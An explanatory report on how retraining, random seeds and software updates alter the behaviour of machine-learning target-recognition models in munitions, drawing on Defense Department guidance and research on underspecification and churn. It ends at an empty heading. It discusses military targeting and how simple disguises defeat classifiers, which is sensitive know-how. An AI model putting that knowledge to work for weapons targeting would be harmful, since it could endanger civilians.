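# How retraining and software updates change the behaviour of weapons that use machine learning

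## How a weapon's learned software is made, frozen and updated

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a program that tells a tank from a tractor, engineers collect many pictures of both, label each one, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Armed forces use such software to pick out objects in camera and sonar images, and some weapons now carry it. *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026) describes a Ukrainian company that fits an image recognition system to first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a video link.

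Like all software, these programs change over their service life, but the changes are unusually hard to inspect. Aegis, the air-defence system on many American warships, and the land-based Patriot were for decades the standard examples of automated weapons, and programmers wrote their rules by hand. The US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), notes that engineers can trace why such a system turned a given input into a given output, even after an accident. A programmer who edits a rule can also point to the line that changed. A learned image recognition program may instead hold hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, which generally have no straightforward interpretation, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Retraining can shift all of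 these numbers at once, so someone has to run the old and new software on the same inputs to find out how the weapon's behaviour has changed.

### From labelled images to a munition

A guided munition with a camera in its nose might fly over an area, sort the vehicles below into "military" and "not military", and steer at one it has classified as military. The sorting is done by the model, the learned component that turns sensor data into an output.

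The Department of Defense's guidebook divides model development into specification, data preparation, training and assessment. During specification, the developers choose the model's input data and outputs and decide how they will measure success. They also choose the type of model. For images this is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The result of the arithmetic depends on numbers inside the model called weights, which have no useful values until training sets them.

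Developers next collect data, often a great deal of it. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of drone video from the war to train targeting models. Before raw video can train a model like the munition's, people have to go through the frames, mark the vehicles and record which are military. Developers also remove corrupt images, correct wrong labels, bring everything to a common scale and sometimes add synthetic images of scenes they lack. These choices affect how the weapon behaves. If nobody filmed a certain type of vehicle, or labellers put it in the wrong class, later steps may not fix the problem.

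Before training starts, the developers set aside some of the labelled images, typically 10 to 30 per cent, as the standard test set. These come from the same kind of data as the images used for training. The rest go into the training run, a single execution of the training procedure, which produces one set of weights. The computer repeatedly passes a batch of images through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, L(w) is the average error on the batch, ∇L(w) is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η is the size of the step. During the run, the developers check progress on a further portion of the data, the validation set, and use the results to tune the procedure. They stop when the error no longer falls.

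Training is partly random. The computer draws the starting values of the weights at random, shuffles the order of the images, and may randomly crop or flip them to make the training data more varied. A number called the random seed fixes all these choices for one training run. A developer who uses the same seed, data, code and hardware can in principle get the same weights again, but changing the seed usually produces different weights.

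The developers then run the finished model on the standard test set and count how often it is right. A high score shows that the model can handle new images that resemble its training images. It is much weaker evidence of how the model handles edge cases, which are inputs that are rare in the training data or absent from it, such as a disguised vehicle or images from an unfamiliar camera. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an edge case that appeared in an October 2020 sales presentation. An executive of a military sensor company showed a video of an algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

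The Department of Defense warns testers that many learned models have no clear edge between the conditions they handle well and those they don't. A very small change in the input can flip the output, and failures may be scattered among conditions in which the model otherwise does well. A dirty lens may be enough to cause one. For an aircraft, by contrast, engineers can usually state the limits of safe operation as a range of speeds and altitudes, and behaviour inside those limits changes smoothly.

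Once the model passes its assessment, the developers normally freeze it. They save the weights to a file and allow no further training, so the model does not learn while in use. They also fix the threshold, the score above which the munition's software treats a vehicle as military. Engineers convert the file into a form that the munition's small onboard chip can run, combine it with the software for the camera, navigation and steering, and load the package into the weapon. The package gets a name or number that identifies it as a version, a fixed state of the weapon's software to which test results and approvals apply. If the model kept changing, those results would no longer describe it.

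### The same weights in every weapon

All munitions of the same version carry the same model weights, so if one misidentifies a lorry in an image, the others will make the same mistake given that image. Human gunners differ in training and eyesight, so one may recognise a lorry that another misjudges.

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a flaw in one system probably exists in all identical ones, so commanders have to consider the damage that all weapons of that type could do if they began to fail together. Ordinary software has already caused a failure of this kind. Scharre recounts how eight F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. Everybody knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it.

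A flaw in a shared recognition model will often show up in one munition after another rather than in all of them at once, because weapons in the field don't all receive the same image at the same moment. An enemy can speed this up with a disguise, since one that works against one munition will probably work against the rest and is easy to repeat. The harm depends partly on whether a person sees the output before anything happens. The maritime news site gCaptain reported on US Navy underwater drones whose models help to tell fish traps from explosives, with sailors reviewing the images. Nobody can do the same for a munition that picks its own target from the air.

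Updates spread the same way. An update is any change to the software of a fielded weapon, whether or not the developer has retrained a model. It can fix a fault in every weapon that receives it or introduce a new one into all of them at once. Weapons still waiting for the update in a depot keep the old behaviour.

### Tyres on the tanks

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* recounts a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a 2025 symposium, in which the enemy starts putting tyres on its tanks. The munition's model learned from pictures of bare tanks, so when tyres break up the outline and cover the surfaces, the score drops below the threshold. The munition flies on, and so does every other copy. The developer gathers footage of the disguised tanks, has it labelled, adds it to the old training data and trains the model again. A new version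 is ready to go out within days.

The US Navy has already retrained models at a similar pace. The traditional way to add a target type, as the research company Draper describes it in *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly*, is to get more data, repeat the whole training process, and then develop and deploy a new model. For the Navy's underwater drones this used to take about six months. In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, cut the time to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported new money for the software company Domino and its partners to keep developing, deploying and retraining models for these drones, with a scope that now reaches beyond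 mines. The Navy's experience shows that fast retraining is feasible, but not how much extra checking a munition would need, because finding objects on the seabed for a sailor to check is a more forgiving job than choosing a target for a warhead.

The developer's new version will differ from the old one for several reasons, which are easier to understand apart.

Repeating a training run with the same data and procedure but a new random seed produces different weights. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, instructs testers to allow for the possibility that the same training inputs will produce different models. Researchers use the term "underspecification" when such models score alike on the standard test set but behave differently elsewhere.

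Retraining is a new training run, from scratch or from the old weights, usually on revised data. In the tyre case, the developer wants to change only whether the model recognises the disguised tanks. But the run adjusts weights that the model also uses for every other vehicle, so other outputs may change too. Churn is the share of inputs on which the old and new models disagree, and a negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

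Other updates may leave the trained weights unchanged. An engineer might lower the threshold so that more vehicles are classified as military, convert the model to run on a new chip, or replace the software that prepares the camera image. Any of these changes can alter what the munition does.

A single release often combines all of these changes. The developer who retrains for tyres will probably also use a new random seed, convert the result and perhaps adjust the threshold. If the munition then starts to misjudge farm vehicles, the cause could be the new images, the seed or the conversion, and the only way to tell them apart is to vary one at a time and compare the results.

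In all these cases a developer changes the software and releases a new version, whereas the weights of a weapon that learns while deployed change during service without a new release. Lockheed Martin advertises something closer to this for Aegis in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More*, saying the system can now "learn and adapt" without a lengthy upgrade. Changes between versions are also a separate problem from the difficulty of predicting what one frozen model will do, which would remain even if nobody changed the software again.

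### Who checks the software

Testing is meant to show how well the weapon performs and under what conditions it fails. The developer tests the model first, and government testers then test both the model and the complete weapon. The Department of Defense's manual requires them to keep an independent test set that the developer never sees, including unfamiliar kinds of input. After an update they also need a regression test, which checks that the change has not broken what worked before. For the munition, that means trying the new version on bare tanks and civilian lorries as well as on tanks with tyres.

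Certification is a formal statement, based on evidence, that a particular version meets a particular standard. In the United States, the manager of the weapons programme is responsible for obtaining the required certificates, and the authority for each subject decides whether to grant them. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists safety, interoperability with other systems and cybersecurity among the certifications a system needs before it enters service.

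Configuration control is the practice of identifying every part of a system, approving each change and recording what is installed where. The programme office and the developer share this work. It is meant to let an investigator determine which version a given munition carried on a given day, and whether that was the version that passed the tests. For learned software, the records must cover more than what is installed on the weapon, so the guidebook calls for version control of the training data as well as the model.

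Legal review is a state's assessment of whether it can lawfully use a new or modified weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires the treaty's parties to conduct these reviews. The United States has not joined the treaty but conducts reviews under its own policy. According to the Lieber Institute's article, lawyers in the National Security Law Division normally conduct the US Army's reviews and ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. The lawyers depend on engineers for part of the answer. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism among the facts that reviewers should examine. In the munition, much of that accuracy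 comes from the weights that the developer has just replaced.

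## Why training twice on the same data gives two different models

Suppose the munition's developer trains the model again and changes only the random seed. The old and new models will score about the same on the standard test set but disagree on some of its images, and they will often disagree on a larger share of edge cases. Retraining for any other purpose also introduces unintended differences like these.

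### Where chance enters a training run

The first random choice is the starting weights. A neural network consists of many small computing units arranged in layers. If every unit in a layer started with the same weights, training would give them all the same corrections and they would stay identical. The computer therefore sets the starting weights to different random values, which influence what each unit ends up responding to.

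The order of the images matters because each step uses an estimate of the slope ∇L(w) based on only the few hundred images in that batch. A batch with many snow scenes changes the weights differently from a batch with many desert scenes, and each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Two runs that go through the same images in different orders therefore follow different paths.

Altering the images at random, such as by cropping or flipping them, adds more variation between runs. Many procedures also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the model can't depend too heavily on a few of them.

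Rounding can also make two training runs differ, and it is easier to overlook. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result is rounded down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics chip divides such sums among many small processors and may combine their results in a different order each time. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003 per cent in the output of one such operation. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a speed test for training hardware, notes that when many machines train one model together, their corrections can also arrive in varying order.

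A seed may not control all of this. Rounding order has no seed, and engineers can only switch its variation on or off. In one of the MLPerf tests, the length of training varied considerably between runs that shared a seed. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that combine images and text, reports that its seed setting changed the starting weights and dropout but not the shuffling, so three runs with "different seeds" all went through the examples in the same order.

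Any one source of chance in training, even rounding, can make two models differ about as much as all the sources together. Summers and Dinneen tested this with CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained 100 models for each source, varying that source and holding the others fixed. When only the starting weights varied, pairs of models disagreed on 10.7 per cent of the test images. The figure was 10.6 per cent for image order, 10.7 per cent for random alterations to the images and 10.5 per cent for rounding. When all the sources varied at once, it was again 10.7 per cent.

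### How training amplifies a tiny difference

Summers and Dinneen trained a model with every source of chance under control, then trained it again after altering one starting weight by one bit, the smallest change the computer can store. In their example, this changed the weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (a full pass through the training images), 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, both scored about 90 per cent. But across 100 such runs, each with a different weight altered, pairs of models disagreed on 10.6 per cent of test images, about as much as models trained with entirely different random seeds.

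The training rule helps to explain why a tiny difference between two runs can grow. Suppose one run has weights w and the other has w + ε, where ε is tiny. Both update their weights by the same rule, w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size and ∇L(w) is the slope of the error at that run's own weights. After one step the gap between the runs is approximately (I − ηH)ε, where I is the identity matrix and H describes how the slope changes from place to place. In a direction with curvature h, the step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. If the error surface is a gentle bowl, with h between 0 and 2/η, the gap shrinks and both runs settle at the same minimum. The gap grows if the surface curves downwards like a ridge, which makes h negative, or if it is a valley so steep that h exceeds 2/η and each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it.

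Linear models, which have no layers between input and output, have an error surface shaped like a single bowl. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in such a model, no test prediction changed. Adding one intermediate layer made the outcome unstable.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained model, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on identical batches in identical order. They measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. This error stays low if both sets lie in the same valley and rises if a ridge separates them. Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a ridge, while the same change half a per cent of the way through had much less effect. Rearranging the units of one model to match the other did not remove the ridge, which suggests that the models compute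 different things rather than differing only in the order of their units. The distance between runs did not grow exponentially, so repeated multiplication by a constant factor is too simple a description of the whole run.

Developers seem unlikely to avoid most of the difference by sharing the sensitive early phase between runs. When Summers and Dinneen kept the first 50 of 500 epochs identical and introduced randomness only afterwards, the final models' accuracies varied almost as much as without the shared start. Their runs were exposed to new randomness at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single small change. Kwok and colleagues also note that models in the same valley can still perform differently on individual examples.

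Jordan (2023) reproduced the effect in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* by multiplying one starting weight by 1.001 and training for 128 epochs. Pairs of networks that differed only in that starting weight disagreed on 5.14 per cent of test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for pairs trained with different seeds.

### Repeatable training

A developer can make a training run repeatable by fixing every seed and forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Summers and Dinneen report that the fixed order slows those operations by about 15 per cent. An investigator can then repeat the run to check that the file in the weapon came from the stated data. An engineer can repeat it to find out whether a supposedly harmless change to the training code had any effect.

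Being able to reproduce a model does not show that the model is right. If training with seed 7 produces a model that mistakes grain trailers for rocket launchers, it will produce that model every time. Seed 8, an equally arbitrary choice, may produce a model that doesn't make this mistake.

Fixing the seed doesn't keep the model the same if something else changes. If changing one bit in one weight can make a training run produce a different model, so can adding one image, because it alters at least one batch. A developer who retrains from scratch with added tyre images and the old seed should expect roughly as much incidental difference as with a new seed, in addition to any changes the model learns from the new images.

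### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem its present name and tested for it in several fields. Their definition starts from the training distribution P, the kind of data from which both the training images and the standard test set come. The expected error of a model f on this distribution is

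R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is an input, Y its correct label, ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer and E the average over P. Let F be all the models the developer's design allows. Within it is a set F* of models whose expected error is nearly as low as possible. One can write this as R_P(f) ≤ R_min + δ, with R_min the lowest achievable error and δ a small tolerance.

A training procedure is underspecified if F* contains many models that it could return. The procedure selects models only by their error on P, which gives no basis for choosing among the members of F*, so the seed in effect determines which one it returns. This becomes a problem when the members have different errors on some other distribution Q, such as images from an unfamiliar camera.

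D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from the first weeks can be used to estimate this difference but not β and D separately, no matter how many are collected. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 5. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 30 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and about 15 per cent in the second.

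A neural network often has far more weights than it has training images, so many different sets of weights can fit the same images. One version of a munition's model might separate tanks from lorries mainly by the turret, and another mainly by the tracks. Both would do well on pictures of bare tanks, but if crews piled tyres on the turrets, only the version that relies on the tracks would still work.

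Models also commonly fail in new conditions because their training data contains a misleading pattern. If every tank in the training data stood in snow, the best-scoring models would all rely partly on snow, and every run would have the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Better data can fix this kind of fault. With underspecification, identical runs produce models with different faults, so a developer can tell which problem is present by training several models and comparing them.

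In their main experiment on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 models of a standard type, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. These models differed only in their seed. They also took a much larger model, Big Transfer (BiT), already trained on some 300 million images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. They tested all the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on artificially degraded copies of them and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points after the ± sign.

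| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores were more than twenty times as spread out on pixelated images as on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues found no correlation distinguishable from zero between a run's standard score and its score on the degraded images. A developer who trained fifty models and kept the one with the highest standard score would have had no particular reason to expect it to do well on pixelated images.

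Pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16.0 per cent of images in ImageNet and 50.9 per cent in ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings. Pairs of BiT models disagreed on 6.4 and 25.3 per cent. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of the unusual settings, because ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet and these are harder than average. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, ResNet-50 models disagreed on 24.5 per cent and BiT models on 9.4 per cent, so the unusual settings roughly doubled disagreement for ResNet-50 and multiplied it by 2.7 for BiT. ResNet-50 was wrong about three quarters of the time on ObjectNet, so many of its disagreements there must be between two wrong answers. This cannot happen with the munition, because it has only two possible outputs and one of its models must be right whenever two disagree.

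A second experiment is closer to the problem of an unfamiliar sensor. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values at the last stage of training. The models' performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models had nearly the same confidence on all four familiar camera types but clearly different confidence on the new one. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera type, against 3,712 in the standard test set, and scores vary more by chance in small samples. A statistical test that allowed for this still favoured a real difference (p = 0.007).

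### The case that the differences are harmless

Jordan argues that much of the variation in test scores between runs comes from which images happen to be in the test set, rather than from some models being better in general. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the randomness, and the best run scored 1.4 points above the worst. He then split the test set into two halves. The run with the highest score on the first half scored no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Training many models and keeping the one with the highest score would therefore have gained little.

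His explanation is that a fully trained network's errors on different images are nearly independent. One test image was right in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would be right in 21.97 per cent of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83. The score of a run then resembles the total of many separate coin flips. To find the real variation, Jordan subtracts what the coin flips would produce:

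σ² = n/(n − 1) × [Var(err_S) − (1/n²) Σ Var(err_i)].

Here n is the number of test images, err_S is a run's error rate on the test set, and err_i is its error on image i. The variances are across runs. The remaining variance, σ², estimates how much the runs' error rates would differ on unlimited fresh data of the same kind. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was about 0.15 points on the test set and an estimated 0.033 on unlimited data. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 0.118 and 0.034.

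Jordan also derives a rule of thumb for tasks with two outputs. If the share of training runs that choose a class matches how often that class is correct, the variance of the test score is roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. A munition model with a 5 per cent error rate and a test set of 1,000 images would therefore show a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between runs by chance alone. If a new version scores half a point lower than the old one, the programme office has only weak evidence that it is worse.

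In recent work on more demanding tasks, standard scores are also usually stable, with some exceptions. *Order Matters* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points across three seeds for object detectors, which both locate and name objects. *NIF* (2026) reports at most 0.105 points for two detectors for aerial and satellite images, each retrained with four seeds. *LUMA* (2026), on models that outline objects pixel by pixel, reports 0.13 to 0.15 points for most models on one test but 0.89 for another model on the same test.

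So Jordan is right about average accuracy under familiar conditions, if the developer has enough data and trains for long enough. With only 4 epochs of training, the real standard deviation in his experiment was 0.52 points rather than 0.033. A shortage of data can increase the variation much more. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes detectors that developers adapt to new objects from a few examples. Across three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28 per cent of the mean score. On one collection, the score was 24.1 with one seed and 11.0 with another. In a war, a developer could be short of both data and time, with a few dozen pictures of a new disguise and a few days to train.

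Average accuracy also doesn't show which images a model gets wrong. Other researchers first found that two runs disagree about as often as each of them errs, and Jordan proves this under the same assumption that gives the rule of thumb. Suppose two versions of the munition's model each have a 5 per cent error rate and disagree on 5 per cent of vehicles. Because the model has only two possible outputs, exactly one version is wrong whenever they disagree. Each version is therefore wrong alone on 2.5 per cent of vehicles, and both are wrong on another 2.5 per cent. Changing the seed has replaced half of the errors without changing the error rate. Real models follow this only approximately. The ResNet-50 runs of D'Amour and colleagues erred on 24.1 per cent of ImageNet images and disagreed on 16.0 per cent.

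Which images a model gets wrong hardly matters on a website that sorts holiday photographs. It matters more in a munition, because every copy repeats the same error. If the new version misjudges the type of lorry that farmers use where an army is fighting, those farmers may be attacked even though the model's average accuracy has not changed.

Jordan excludes edge cases from his conclusion. He tested his 1,000 ImageNet networks on several collections that differ from their training data. The real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.179 points on ObjectNet, 0.181 on a collection that includes many artistic renderings and 0.257 on sketches. On sketches, about one pair in every 50 runs would differ by more than a point. The variance there is more than fifty times that on ordinary ImageNet photographs. These differences in average accuracy are modest, but they are real differences between models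 that would not disappear with a larger test set.

Jordan points to a possible reason in work by Cohen-Wang and colleagues on a much simpler type of model. Training changes a weight only if the training images contain the feature it responds to. Suppose one weight responds to the texture of rubber on top of a vehicle, and none of the training images show this. That weight stays close to its random starting value. It has no effect on the output until a tank with tyres on top appears, and then the output depends partly on that random value. The weights in a deep network interact, so this explanation can only be approximate, but it fits the pattern Jordan measured.

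### Evidence from military images

The most direct public measurement comes from *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study by the US Navy and the munitions directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory. The researchers trained 50 networks, each from different random starting weights, to sort radar images into ten types of military vehicle. The training images were simulated, with the radar pointed down at a shallow angle. The tests included more simulated images, real images from similar angles and real images from a much steeper angle of about 30 degrees. They examined four of the models, A to D, in detail. The table gives the percentage of images each of these models classified correctly.

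| Test images | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, held out from training | 95.7 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 96.1 |
| Real, similar angles | 69.0 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| Real, steep angle | 26.3 | 67.5 | 44.7 | 80.7 |

Testing on simulated images would not have shown that A was a much worse model than D. At the steep angle, D was right about three times as often as A. The contrast is partly due to selection, because Rainey and colleagues picked A and D as the lowest and highest scorers on a set of real images. A developer with real images at ordinary angles would have rejected A, but would have had no reason to prefer B to C. Those two scored within about a point of each other on both easier tests, but B beat C by 23 points at the steep angle.

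Across all 50 models, average accuracy per vehicle type ranged from 87.7 to 97.0 per cent on held-out simulated images, and from 10.5 to 95.6 per cent on the steep-angle images. The lowest score is about what random guessing among ten types would achieve. The steep-angle set had only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the exact figures are unreliable. But every model was tested on the same 114 images, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a wide spread.

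Rainey and colleagues also tested whether a method that flags images unlike the training data could predict poor performance. At the steep angle, it flagged the most images for model D, the most accurate of the four. Across all 50 models, the share of flagged images had essentially no relation to accuracy on that test.

In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) used a radar simulator built for the French defence ministry. They too trained 50 models on simulated images and tested them on real ones, but reported results for averages of ten models at a time. The overall accuracy of these averages stayed between 74.4 and 76.2 per cent, but accuracy on individual vehicles varied more. For the BTR-60, a Soviet-designed troop carrier, it ranged from 54.4 to 64.1 per cent depending on which ten models were averaged.

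Beyond these two studies there is little military evidence. Both take their real images from MSTAR, a public radar collection from the 1990s, and both train on simulations, which widens the gap between training and use. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* gives a hint about thermal cameras. One of its collections, named flir-camera-objects after a maker of such cameras, was among those where the spread between three seeds reached 37 to 43 per cent of the mean score. A collection of aerial images of airports was among the steadiest, at 12 to 14 per cent. Neither result comes from a weapon, and there appear to be no public figures for how much the model in any fielded munition changes with the seed. The general research gives good reason to expect a difference on edge cases, but it does not show how large that difference would be for a given weapon.

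### Larger models and averages of several models

Separately trained copies of a larger model usually agree more under familiar conditions. In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiments, pairs of 6-layer networks disagreed on 20.1 per cent of test images, pairs of 14-layer networks on 10.7 per cent and pairs of 18-layer networks on 4.8 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found less disagreement between copies of the larger BiT model than between copies of ResNet-50 in every comparison they made. But the BiT copies still disagreed on a quarter of ObjectNet images, and their accuracy on images with altered contrast varied more between runs than ResNet-50's. The contrast result is slightly misleading, because ResNet-50 got so few of those images right that its scores had little room to vary.

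Starting from a model that has already learned from a large general collection of data also helps. Kwok and colleagues found such models far less sensitive to small nudges than models starting from random weights. For some language tasks, however, more of this prior training made them more sensitive again. Larger models can also vary more between runs. When Jordan adapted two versions of the language model BERT to a small task, the real variance between runs was about 100 times as high for the larger version. These results are for text, and whether they carry over to military images is an open question.

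A more direct remedy is to train several models and average their outputs, so that random errors made by only one model tend to cancel out. Summers and Dinneen compared pairs of such averages on CIFAR-10. Two single models gave different answers on 10.7 per cent of images. The figure fell to 6.9 per cent for averages of two models, 4.1 for five, 2.9 for ten and 2.0 for twenty. Each doubling of the number of models removes less disagreement than the one before.

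Most weapons programmes can afford to train twenty models instead of one, but running them on the munition is harder. Ten models of the same size need ten times the arithmetic for each image and ten times the memory for weights. If a munition flies at 40 metres per second and its chip can run one model 20 times per second, it travels 2 metres between one processed image and the next. With ten models on the same chip, it travels 20 metres. A faster chip would draw more power and give off more heat in a small casing. Computing power is already a constraint on larger platforms. For example, the thermal-camera recognition system in *YOLOatr* (2025) had to suit the limited computers on military ground vehicles.

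The developer could use ten smaller models instead, but smaller models are individually less accurate and disagree more. Summers and Dinneen also saved five copies of one model at different points in a single training run. Averages of these copies disagreed on 6.1 per cent of images. This saves training time, but the munition would still have to run five models. Running one model on an image and its mirror image, then averaging the two outputs, takes only two passes and reduced disagreement to 8.2 per cent.

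Averaging the models' weights would avoid the extra load, because the result is a single model of the original size. This works only if no ridge separates the models, since the averaged weights lie on the straight line between them. There is usually a ridge between models trained from different random starting weights. Earlier research that Kwok and colleagues review found that models adapted from the same pretrained network often have no ridge between them, but these models also share any faults in that network, which averaging can't remove.

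Averaging models has mostly proved useful on standard test sets, but the radar results of Camus and colleagues are less encouraging. Averaging ten models raised accuracy on real images by only 0.88 percentage points. The average recognised between 78.1 and 85.0 per cent of the images of the D7 bulldozer, one of ten vehicle types in the test, depending on which ten models were used.

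## What changes when a model is retrained on revised data

When the munition's developer adds pictures of tanks covered in tyres to the training data and retrains the model, the new model will also classify some other vehicles differently. The new pictures cause some of these changes, and others come from randomness in training, which changes some classifications even when the data stays the same.

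### How new images affect other vehicles

The decision boundary is the set of all possible images whose score exactly equals the munition's threshold. Every score depends on the same weights, so when training moves the boundary to include one kind of vehicle, it can also move the boundary in places far from any image the developer added.

Retraining can change how a model classifies objects that were not in the new data. For example, a toy model might add 3 points for a visible turret and 2 for visible tracks, subtract 1 for each visible tyre, and classify anything above 0 as military. A bare tank scores 5 and a lorry with six wheels scores −6. A tank with six tyres hiding its turret scores 2 − 6 = −4, so the munition ignores it. Training on pictures of such tanks might cut the penalty for each tyre from 1 point to 0.2. The disguised tank then scores 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and counts as military.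 Bare tanks still score 5 and ordinary lorries score −1.2, so a test on those vehicles would reveal no errors. But the score for a six-wheeled lorry carrying a tracked digger also rises from −4 to 0.8, so the model now classifies it as a target, even though no pictures of diggers were added.

If the training data had included labelled pictures of diggers on lorries, training would also have adjusted the weights towards classifying them correctly. Keeping the old data in the training set preserves the model's accuracy only on the kinds of vehicle that data contains, and only partly, because different images can require opposite changes to the same weight.

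Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, measured the conflict between improving a model on average and improving it on each image. Let g be the average slope of the error over a batch and g_i the slope for image i alone. A training step of size η changes the error on image i by approximately −η(g · g_i). If g · g_i is negative, the step that improves the average makes the model worse on that image. In a small network learning from 1,000 photographs of house numbers, this was still true of many images late in training. The researchers then replaced g at every step with the closest direction that conflicted with no image. This prevented many negative flips during training, but some remained. The method also requires a separate slope for every training image at every step, which would take a great deal of computation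 for a large collection.

Correcting a label reverses the direction in which an image moves the weights. In a model like the toy one, with the usual error measure for classification, an image with features x contributes (p − y)x to the slope, where p is the model's probability for "military" and y is the label, 1 or 0. Changing y from 0 to 1 changes the contribution by −x, whatever p is. If labellers had marked 200 armoured recovery vehicles as civilian by mistake, retraining on the corrected labels would raise the scores of other vehicles with tracks and a heavy hull, including some bulldozers. The experiments described below changed the amount of data or the number of classes rather than the labels, so they don't show how much churn a correction causes.

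Removing training data leaves the model's behaviour less constrained. A developer might delete all the footage from a faulty camera without noticing that it included most of the snow scenes. The retrained model would then have few examples of snow to learn from, and its behaviour in snow would depend more on the random seed used in training.

A new target class gives every image another possible answer. A model with several outputs computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Its margin on an image is

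γ = z_y − max z_j, taken over all classes j other than y,

where z_y is the score for the correct class. If the other scores stay the same, an extra class can shrink the margin but never widen it. Suppose the developer adds an output for mobile rocket launchers, many of which sit on a lorry chassis. A civilian lorry that scored 4 for "lorry" and 1 for "tank" had a margin of 3. If it scores 3.5 for "launcher", the margin is down to 0.5, and a small further change in the weights can make the answer wrong.

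Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a network on half the classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and then trained a new one on all 100. On images of the original 50 classes, the error rate rose from 33.3 to 40.4 per cent. On ImageNet it rose from 25.6 to 28.4 per cent. Some loss is expected because the new model has twice as many classes to choose from. A programme office that adds a target type should not assume the weapon will recognise the old types as well as before.

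### Counting the answers that an update breaks

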